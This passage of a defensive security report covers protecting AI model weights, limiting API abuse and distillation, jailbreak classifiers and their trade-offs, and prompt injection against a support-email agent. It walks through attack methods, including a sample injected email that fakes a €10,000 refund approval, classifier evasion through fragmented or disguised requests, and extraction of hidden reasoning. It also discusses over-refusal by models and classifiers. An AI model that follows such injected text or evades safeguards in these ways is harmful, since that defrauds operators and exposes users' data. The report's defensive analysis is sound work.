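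A scan is preventive only if nobody can load the file until it passes. MOAT's prototype only records what it finds, so the retailer would have to add the blocking step itself. It could put new files in a quarantine folder and load them on a machine with no internet connection and no keys while MOAT monitors them. MOAT would still detect an attempt to connect, even though the connection would fail. If a file passed, the retailer would add its hash to an approved list, and the production servers would load only files whose hashes are on that list.

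### Keeping the weights from leaving

To steal a private model's weights, an attacker has to reach a machine or account that can read them, obtain them unencrypted and move them elsewhere. Copying a model's behaviour through its API is a different attack, which requires controls at deployment.

Encryption prevents anyone who steals a disk, a backup or a file in transit from reading the weights without the key. It does little against an attacker who controls a server running the model, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. The developer should store the keys separately from the weights and let each server decrypt the weights only into temporary memory.

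Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use. Special hardware keeps part of the memory encrypted or isolated, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. Before the server receives the key that decrypts the weights, its processor produces a signed statement of which software is running. A separate key service checks the statement and releases the key only if the software is on an approved list, so an attacker who installs a modified program doesn't get it. The protection fails if the approved software has a bug that leaks the weights, or if an attacker can defeat the hardware. Confidential computing also makes debugging harder and can slow the model down.

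Keeping fewer copies of the weights gives an attacker fewer places to steal them from. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then about 18% with 20 copies (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 3% with three. In practice, the copies often share an administrator or a cloud account, so one stolen password may expose them all, and deleting 17 copies would then help much less.

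Most researchers need to use or train a model but don't need to handle the weights file. A developer can give them an interface that runs approved jobs and returns only the results. The developer can also require a second person, using separate credentials, to approve any job that exports weights, as it does for changes to a training run. Two employees can still collude, and waiting for approval slows urgent repairs.

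### Slowing the copy down

Large models have one advantage for the defender, which is that they take a long time to copy over a slow connection. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte. Suppose the developer limits all outbound traffic from the machines that hold it to 1 megabyte per second. The time to copy the file is its size divided by the speed:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

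At 1 gigabyte per second, the same copy would take about 17 minutes. The limit is preventive if the attacker gives up or loses access before the copy is complete. Otherwise it gives the security team time to notice the transfer and cut it off.

The value of this extra time depends on how well the team detects theft. If the team has an independent 20% chance of stopping the theft each day, a copy that takes t days has a 0.8ᵗ chance of being completed.

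| Situation | Time needed | Chance the theft is completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB at 1 GB per second | 17 minutes | over 99% |
| 1 TB at 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 8% |
| Compressed to 250 GB, at 1 MB per second | 2.9 days | 52% |
| 1 TB through ten connections, each limited to 1 MB per second | 1.2 days | 77% |

In the third row, the attacker first reduces each weight from 16 bits to four, which usually makes a model only somewhat worse. The limit should therefore be based on the size of the smallest useful copy. The fourth row shows why the limit has to cover all connections combined. A patient attacker might also stay well below the limit and hide the data in ordinary traffic, which would take longer but might make each day's transfer harder to spot.

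A strict limit on outgoing data can be practical for a text service because text uses little bandwidth. If each user receives about 200 bytes of text per second, 1 megabyte per second is enough for 5,000 users at once, ignoring connection overhead. A service with millions of users, or one that generates video, needs far more. Developers can keep the strict limit on the machines used for research and storage, but the machines that serve customers also hold the weights, so they need their own limit.

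A network limit protects small models much less. If the retailer's fine-tuned model takes up 14 gigabytes, an attacker copying it at 1 megabyte per second could finish in just under four hours, overnight while nobody is watching. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a hard drive either, so developers also have to control who can enter the data centre and what they can plug in.

### Security levels and current commitments

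How much security a developer needs depends on who might try to steal the model. In 2024, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues proposed five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker a system could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
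| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, restricting the interfaces to the weights and using confidential computing. The security levels are useful for setting a goal, but a developer at SL3 still doesn't know how likely a theft is this year, since that also depends on how many attackers try.

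Some developers later made similar commitments. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to recommend stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger security for its model Claude Opus 4, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights and early limits on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic aimed these measures chiefly at sophisticated non-state attackers and did not claim they would withstand a determined intelligence agency.

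The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories commit to defining which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The listed measures include a register of every place that holds the weights, encryption in storage and transit, and confidential computing where feasible, but signatories can use other measures that achieve the same objectives. Each signatory decides whether to defend against states as well, so two companies can both follow the Code and have quite different levels of protection.

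### Once the weights are public

The Code's commitment to protect a model's weights ends once the developer lets anyone download them. Encryption, confidential computing, two-person access and bandwidth limits then serve no purpose for that version. As with stolen weights, the developer can't take back the copies, and its filters and query limits don't apply to them.

Signing and safe file formats become more important because many more people will download the model, often from someone other than the developer. The developer must still protect its signing key and any unpublished versions.

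A company that builds on a public model may need to protect its own version. The retailer's base model is free to download, so there is little to gain by stealing it, but the fine-tuned version was trained on several years of customers' emails and may reproduce parts of them. Someone who copied it could query it without limit to extract names and addresses.

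## Deployment: limiting who can query the model and what it returns

An attacker often needs only an account to jailbreak a model or copy its behaviour. The operator can limit who gets an account and how many requests each account can send, return less information in each answer, and block requests or answers that look dangerous.

### Accounts, keys and quotas

Authentication identifies the account behind each request. RAND advises operators to give every application its own API token, a secret string that the program sends with each request, and only the privileges it needs. For example, a retailer might give each small shop a separate token. If one shop accidentally publishes its token, the retailer can cancel it without cutting off the others. Because the token's privileges are limited, anyone who finds it before then can use it only to draft replies.

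A quota limits how many requests each account can send in a given period, which reduces the number of tries an attacker gets. But an attacker with m accounts, each with a quota of q requests, still gets m × q tries per period.

If each account can send 1,000 requests a month, a competitor that wants a million answers from the retailer's assistant to train its own model could spread its requests across many accounts. The retailer may be able to identify accounts that belong together and make each group share one quota.

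| Competitor's accounts | Accounts the retailer links | Answers per month | Time to collect a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1,000 | 83 years |
| 1,000 | None | 1,000,000 | 1 month |
| 1,000 | All, in 20 groups | 20,000 | about 4 years |
| 1,000 | 900, in 18 groups | 118,000 | 8.5 months |

In the last row, the 100 accounts the retailer failed to link supply 85% of the answers. Linking therefore has to catch nearly all of an attacker's accounts to do much to limit bulk copying.

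Identity checks make accounts harder to get. A competitor can open a thousand accounts for almost nothing if each requires only an email address. If the operator instead requires a company registration and a payment card in the company's name for each account, the competitor has to forge or buy a thousand of both. The checks also put off some honest customers, and the operator has to protect the documents it collects.

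Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which many ordinary business customers would exceed. One proxy network, a service that resells access to models, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

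Anthropic linked accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a US government advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, also recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Linking is preventive only if the system automatically applies a shared quota or a block to the linked accounts. It can also mistakenly link two honest businesses that share an office network or an accountant's payment card.

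### Keeping the strongest capabilities for vetted users

Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software, and their requests to a model can be identical. An operator that applies one rule to everyone therefore either refuses defenders or helps attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. By then, OpenAI had begun to focus less on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

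OpenAI's current programme is called Daybreak. OpenAI describes the following levels of access on its help page.

| Level | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | General models with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but usual safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
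| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Selected Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples from an earlier version of the programme. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration attack for a published software flaw. For users with trusted access, it wrote the attack but refused to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, would also run it against a live target.

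Vetting keeps most attackers away from these capabilities, but it also makes an approved account more valuable to steal. OpenAI therefore requires phishing-resistant logins for its most permissive models. After approval, an administrator must still turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from listed network addresses, so a thief with a copied token would also need to send requests from one of those addresses.

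The terms forbid customers from reselling access or building it into a product for outsiders. An approved employee can still misuse the model, and OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

An operator can also tighten the rules for accounts it distrusts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. This spares most customers the extra refusals, but an attacker with a new account may face only the ordinary rules.

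### What each answer gives away

The more information an answer contains, the fewer answers an attacker needs to copy the model. Suppose the retailer offers shops a tiny model that estimates the probability p that an email asks for a refund. It uses only x, the number of refund-related words in the email:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = wx + b.

The only secrets are the numbers w and b. If the API returns exact probabilities, two emails with different word counts give the attacker two equations with two unknowns, so two queries are enough to copy the model. A similar model with n inputs takes n + 1 well-chosen queries.

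Rounding makes this harder. If the API rounds p to the nearest 10%, an answer of 90% could stand for any value between 85% and 95%, which puts the left side of the equation between about 1.7 and 2.9. The attacker then needs more queries to narrow down w and b. If the API returns only "refund" or "not a refund", the attacker can find roughly how many words it takes to change the answer, but not how sharply the probability rises around that point.

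Returning less information also makes the service less useful. For example, a shop that sends emails to its staff when the model is unsure how to classify them can do so with a rounded probability, but not with a label alone.

Language models can leak information in a similar way. Before choosing each token, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs showed customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let them raise or lower the scores of specific tokens, a feature called logit bias. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that an attacker could combine these features to recover the last layer of commercial models then in use.

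The last layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers, g, by a large matrix W:

scores = Wg.

Every complete list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h columns. With enough complete lists, an attacker can work out h, the width of the model, and then W itself, apart from a choice of coordinates. The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned complete lists. But OpenAI's API let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens by as much as 100, which revealed scores that were normally hidden.

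The attack in "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. This fell far short of stealing the weight file, because one layer can't answer questions by itself, but it showed that customers could learn exact facts about a model that its owner had kept secret.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. One remedy the researchers suggested was to stop customers from using logit bias and viewing probabilities in the same request. Most customers would probably lose little, since they could still use each feature separately. However, an attacker can recover the scores without seeing probabilities by sending more queries, so this restriction works best with a query budget.

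### Copying answers in bulk

Hiding probabilities doesn't stop a competitor from training its own model on the text of the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but the 2026 disclosures concern companies that allegedly used it without permission.

The US advisory, published in September, names six Chinese companies: the three that Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models through cloud platforms and resellers as well as the developers' own APIs. When one route was blocked, their software switched to another. A quota at one provider can't limit the total a company collects across all of them, so the agencies recommend that providers share information about suspicious activity.

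The agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful as training data. This avoids alerting the copiers, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. The advisory adds that copiers already test the quality of the answers to detect such measures.

The most valuable text a model produces is often the reasoning it writes before its final answer, because another model can learn from it how to reach that answer. Developers commonly hide the full reasoning and show only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign that began by early July and tried to get this hidden text. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing their own reasoning, without breaking into a database or defeating any encryption.

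OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Copying a model takes a great many successes, although one may be enough for an attacker who wants a single dangerous answer. If these rates held in practice, someone copying the model would need 270 times as many attempts to collect the same amount of reasoning.

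Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new measures have cut the data copiers harvest by about 90% to 99%. This figure counts the reasoning tokens that copiers extract, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At the same level of effort, a collection that used to take one month would now take between 10 months and eight years.

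Anthropic limits the movement of a model's reasoning between accounts, uses classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and restricts repeat offenders. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation whose request produced a piece of reasoning can use it again. Anthropic also stops older models, which have weaker protection, from reading reasoning that recent models produced. Otherwise an attacker could get around a recent model's protection by passing its reasoning to an older one.

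Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks. This makes repeated probing expensive, but customers the classifier blocks by mistake may also have to pay. Anthropic puts the rate of such mistakes below 0.1%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, and significant revenue with it.

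Anthropic made these measurements on its own platform, and KultureGeek notes that nobody has independently audited them. They can't show whether the copiers gave up or moved to another provider, which the advisory says they are equipped to do. They also cover only reasoning, so a copier might still collect final answers in bulk.

### Classifiers and their thresholds

Unlike quotas, blocking classifiers make each jailbreak attempt less likely to work. Their effectiveness depends on what they scan and the blocking threshold the operator sets.

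An input classifier checks the request, so it can block an attack before the model generates anything. It may miss a harmful question that the attacker has split into harmless-looking pieces. An output classifier checks the answer and can catch dangerous material however the attacker asked for it, but it may miss an answer in coded language. A classifier can also use the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the request and generates the answer.

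Wherever it looks, the classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and the threshold determines the balance between them. Suppose a service receives 1 million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. At the chosen threshold, the classifier blocks 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the legitimate ones:

100 × 0.95 = 95 hostile requests blocked

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 legitimate requests refused

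Five hostile requests get through, and only about one in 12 refused requests is hostile. An operator that banned accounts after a single refusal would mostly ban honest customers.

The middle row of the next table repeats this example. The other rows show a more lenient and a stricter threshold, using invented but plausible figures.

| Threshold | Hostile requests blocked | Hostile requests that get through | Legitimate requests refused |
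|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | about 100 |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | about 1,000 |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one blocks 15 more attacks and refuses about 900 more legitimate requests, or 60 per attack blocked. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one refuses about 2,250 more legitimate requests for each additional attack it blocks. The strict threshold might be worthwhile if the attack could help someone make a biological weapon and the refused customers only have to rephrase a chemistry question. It would be a poor choice for a service that helps doctors in emergencies.

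Vetted access eases the problem because the operator can set a lenient threshold for people whose work it has checked and a strict one for everyone else.

### From paired classifiers to cheaper screening

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired an input classifier with an output classifier that could stop an answer partway through. The "constitution" is a written description of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic used to generate training examples. To forbid something new, the company can change the description and generate more examples. On Anthropic's test set, the classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

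*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system's successor, reports that the original increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of requests in Anthropic's real traffic. It also reports that attackers could beat the pair of classifiers by hiding a request in scattered fragments or by getting the answer in disguised language. Such attacks can make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. The gap between those two lower scores suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

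Cunningham and colleagues addressed this weakness with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. An answer that looks like a harmless riddle about cooking may prove harmful when read with the request. The new system used about 50% more compute than a rebuilt version of the older pair of classifiers.

They then reduced the computation needed by checking in two stages. A small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier were acceptable, because each led to a second check rather than a refusal.

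The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the model's internal signals. In its simplest form, it calculates

score = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of signals at one token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The training averages the result over 16 tokens before σ is applied, so that one odd word doesn't condemn a harmless answer.

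The probe adds almost no computation because it uses signals the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The two also tend to make different mistakes, so the system combines their scores for any exchange that reaches the second stage.

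Anthropic trialed this version on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At 1 million requests a day, that would mean about 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 refusals.

Anthropic tested how well each version resisted attack by paying people to find jailbreaks that worked on eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

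| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of compute. If the rebuilt pair uses about as much as the original did, the final system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The refusal rate improved less than a comparison with the original 0.38% suggests, because the rebuilt pair had already lowered it to 0.073%.

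There is less evidence that the final system protects better than the older pair. If it were no better, testers would find between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed in which models were protected and how participants were rewarded.

Results also depend on who is attacking. None of the paid participants found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-classifier system. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a subject, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The UK and US government testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked various versions, but all the figures in the table are Anthropic's.

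Tests of classifiers that check an answer as the model writes it may also overstate the protection they give, because the user may have read part of the answer before the classifier blocks it. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier reacted at any point, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate the attackers' success. An operator can hold back each passage until the classifier has checked it, but every user then waits longer.

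Classifiers usually work alongside the model's own refusal training. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tried ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would get at least one answer about 59% of the time. OpenAI also uses classifiers, including some that read internal signals. Its safeguards now consider several conversations together, which makes it harder to spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking chats.

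A company that rents a model through an API normally can't add a probe, because the provider doesn't share the model's internal signals. The retailer could add one, since it runs an open model on its own servers, but it would have to collect its own examples of what to block. A classifier trained to recognise weapons questions won't recognise a customer trying to get another customer's address.

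## Operation: limiting what injected instructions can do

Once the retailer's assistant answers support email, anyone who knows the address can send text to the model. Identity checks and query limits at deployment do little to prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need an account.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens. For the retailer's assistant, the sequence contains the retailer's instructions, a description of the refund tool and the customer's email. The model calculates the probability of each next token from all of them together:

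P(next token | instructions, tool description, email).

The program that runs the assistant can put markers around the email, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model more likely to treat the text between them as information rather than instructions, but doesn't guarantee it. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could change the command the database ran. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, but today's language models have no separate channel for instructions.

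The assistant can't ignore every request in an email either, because handling requests like "please refund my order" is its job. It has to work out which requests the sender is entitled to make, and much of its evidence is text the sender wrote.

Suppose the retailer hasn't yet added the rule that ties refunds to orders, and the refund tool accepts any payee and any amount up to €10,000. An attack could then go as follows:

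1. An attacker emails a complaint about a broken blender. A later paragraph, addressed to the support assistant, claims that the returns team has approved a refund of €10,000 to a particular bank account.
2. The program adds the email to the retailer's instructions and sends everything to the model.
3. The model treats the paragraph as a real approval and writes a refund request with the attacker's account and the full amount.
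4. The program forwards the request to the payment service, using the assistant's login.
5. The payment service accepts the login, finds that the amount is within the limit, and pays.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. In the fifth step, the payment service checked the credential but not whether anyone had authorised this refund, so the attacker didn't need a stolen password or a software bug.

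Real attacks use similar stories. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and claimed that the assistant was fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles and submit details to an outside system. In testing, the email worked 50% of the time with one particular user request. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, an attack in which one email made Microsoft Copilot send out private files.

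To defend itself, the retailer can either make the model less likely to obey the injected instructions in the third step or change the later steps so that obeying them does little harm.

### Making the model less likely to obey

A developer can train a model to rank the sources of its instructions, typically with the operator above the user and both above anything in a document or email. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, and the developer rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. How much of this protection the retailer gets depends mostly on which base model it chooses.

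Marking untrusted text requires no training. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. "Spotlighting" marks or encodes the untrusted text to help the model recognise it, and "sandwich prompting" repeats the real task after the untrusted text. Both are easy to implement, but an attacker who knows about them can write the email with them in mind.

A third option is to screen the email before the assistant reads it. DataFilter, for example, gives a separate model the user's request and the untrusted text, and that model removes hostile instructions while keeping the rest. OpenAI warns that such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. In the refund example, a filter would need the retailer's records, not just the email, to tell whether the returns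 team had really approved the payment.

All three methods depend on what a model has learned, so they can make it less likely to obey injected instructions but can't guarantee that it never will.

### Injection results from 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. People competed to find injections that made leading models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making a payment. The benchmark uses 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, across 28 scenarios.

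| Model | Attacker succeeds in 1 attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

If attempts were independent, a 3.1% chance would grow to about 38% after 15 attempts, well above the measured 20.0%. The measured rate is probably lower because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are almost impossible, so repeated attempts on the hard ones rarely help. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. The attacks were also a fixed set that nobody had adapted to Opus 5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it calls significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

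Anthropic also ran tests in which the attacker refined the attacks. The next table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. "Scenarios" counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
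| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

A low average success rate can hide a serious weakness. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. All of them were in the same scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. For a company whose own system resembled that scenario, the average would understate the risk.

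For coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded in its 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but also noted that OpenAI had admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 129 would still find none about 5% of the time. The attacker also had only ten attempts at each scenario.

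Prompt injection results in one setting are a poor guide to results in another. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts but 29.7% of browser attempts. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

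Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't usually know the target system and repeated attempts may expose them. Someone attacking the retailer's support inbox has more freedom, because the retailer has to accept email from strangers, and an attacker who finds out which open model it uses can download the same model and practise in private.

### Making obedience harmless

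OpenAI describes these attacks as having a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An email is a source, and the refund tool is a sink. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an AI agent as on a human in the same job. Companies expect customers to mislead support staff sometimes, so they limit what any one employee can refund.

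Least privilege means giving the assistant only the permissions its current task needs. When it handles an email from one customer, its login could give access to only that customer's orders. An injected instruction to list every customer's address would then fail, even if the model tried to follow it. The retailer would have to issue a temporary permission for each email, which takes more engineering than one permanent login.

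Narrow tools apply the same idea to individual actions. A general email tool lets the model choose the recipient, while a narrower one can restrict it to replying to the current customer. A tool that looks up one order is safer than one that runs any database query the model writes. But somebody has to build a new tool for each new task.

A spending cap limits the damage when a harmful request gets through. With a €50 cap on each automatic refund and a €1,000 cap on the daily total, an attacker can take at most €1,000 a day and needs at least 20 refunds to do so. The payment service has to count the total itself, because the model may lose track or be misled by an email saying the count has been reset. An attacker could also use up the daily total, so refunds above it should go to staff instead of failing.

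For irreversible actions, the system can require a person's confirmation. When the action is a payment, the confirmation screen should show the payee and amount from the actual request, because the model's own summary may repeat the attacker's false claims. OpenAI's Safe Url feature applies the same principle. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from the conversation, the system either shows the user the exact information and asks for approval or blocks the transmission. Confirmation is preventive because the action does not proceed without approval, but it relies on the person recognising the problem.

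People stop reading confirmations that appear too often. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest three tiers of checks. Reading open data needs only a basic check, changing something inside the user's own environment needs a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and irreversible or external actions need stronger approval. For the retailer, this might mean no prompt for looking up an order, a quick confirmation for changing a delivery note, and a second login for a large refund.

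### Restricting code, network access and documents

Some assistants also write and run code. A correctly configured sandbox, or restricted execution environment, isolates this code much as a developer isolates a training job. As Tallam and Miller note, a sandbox doesn't stop misuse of a permitted function. If the code is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it email private data.

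An allowlist of network destinations lets the assistant contact only approved sites. Without one, an attacker can steal a customer's details by getting the assistant to fetch a page on the attacker's server with the details added to the end of the web address, which the server logs whatever the page returns. An allowlist blocks this unless an approved site lets outsiders post text or see visitor logs. OpenAI notes that preventing leaks through addresses doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, so a permitted page can still contain an injection.

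Assistants often also retrieve documents, such as help articles or notes on earlier complaints, so one malicious document can affect many conversations. Suppose the retailer's assistant saves a summary of each complaint and later searches the summaries for similar cases. An attacker could email a complaint containing a false refund policy, which the assistant might include in its summary and later retrieve when answering someone else.

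The retailer can prevent this by controlling who may write to each collection. Only named staff would publish refund policies, with a second person approving changes, and the assistant would have read-only access to them. Summaries of customers' emails would go into a separate collection, and the assistant would retrieve each one only for the customer concerned. Because this would limit what the assistant learns from past cases, staff could review useful summaries and move them into the shared collection. Tallam and Miller would also label every value taken from an uploaded file, so that it can't trigger an irreversible action without special permission.

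*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests restrictions of this kind by inserting a harmful tool request directly, as if the attacker had already manipulated the model, and checking whether the surrounding system blocks it. This measures the protection from the restrictions separately from the protection the model itself provides, which matters when a company plans to change models.

The paper uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while some of the data it reads contains injected instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the restrictions lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use. Some of the injected instructions failed even without the restrictions, for example because the data the attacker wanted wasn't yet available to the agent.

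### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to find dangerous combinations of permissions. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

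An injected instruction can steal private data only if the assistant reads untrusted input, has access to the data and can send it out, so removing any one of these breaks the attack path. The retailer's assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders, and sends replies and refunds. Removing untrusted input would mean accepting email only from trusted people, which is impossible for customer support. Without access to private data, the assistant could answer only general questions. The retailer could have staff approve every reply and refund so that the assistant couldn't send anything on its own, but it would lose much of the time that the assistant saves.

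The rule allows an agent to have all three properties if it doesn't act autonomously, which means that a person approves its actions or the system checks them by "another reliable means of validation". A payment service that compares every refund with an order is arguably such a check, but it doesn't cover the assistant's replies.

An agent may also change its combination of properties. It can do this by starting a new session with an empty context, which removes any injected text the model has read, or during a session if the change breaks the attack path. For example, an agent might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. This change has to be one-way, because an injection from the web may still be in the context and could make the agent send out the files if it regained the ability to communicate.

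Meta treats a property as removed when the developer has restricted it enough. One of its examples, a travel assistant, reads the web, knows private details and can make bookings. Meta classes it as having only properties A and B, because a person confirms each action and the assistant can't visit web addresses it has made up. Two teams could therefore classify the same agent differently, depending on how much they trust their restrictions.

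Meta doesn't claim that following the rule is enough. A user may confirm a harmful action without reading it, and an agent with only two of the properties can still give false information. For instance, an agent summarizing a document might turn a hidden line into advice to forward the file to an outside address, and the user might follow it.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

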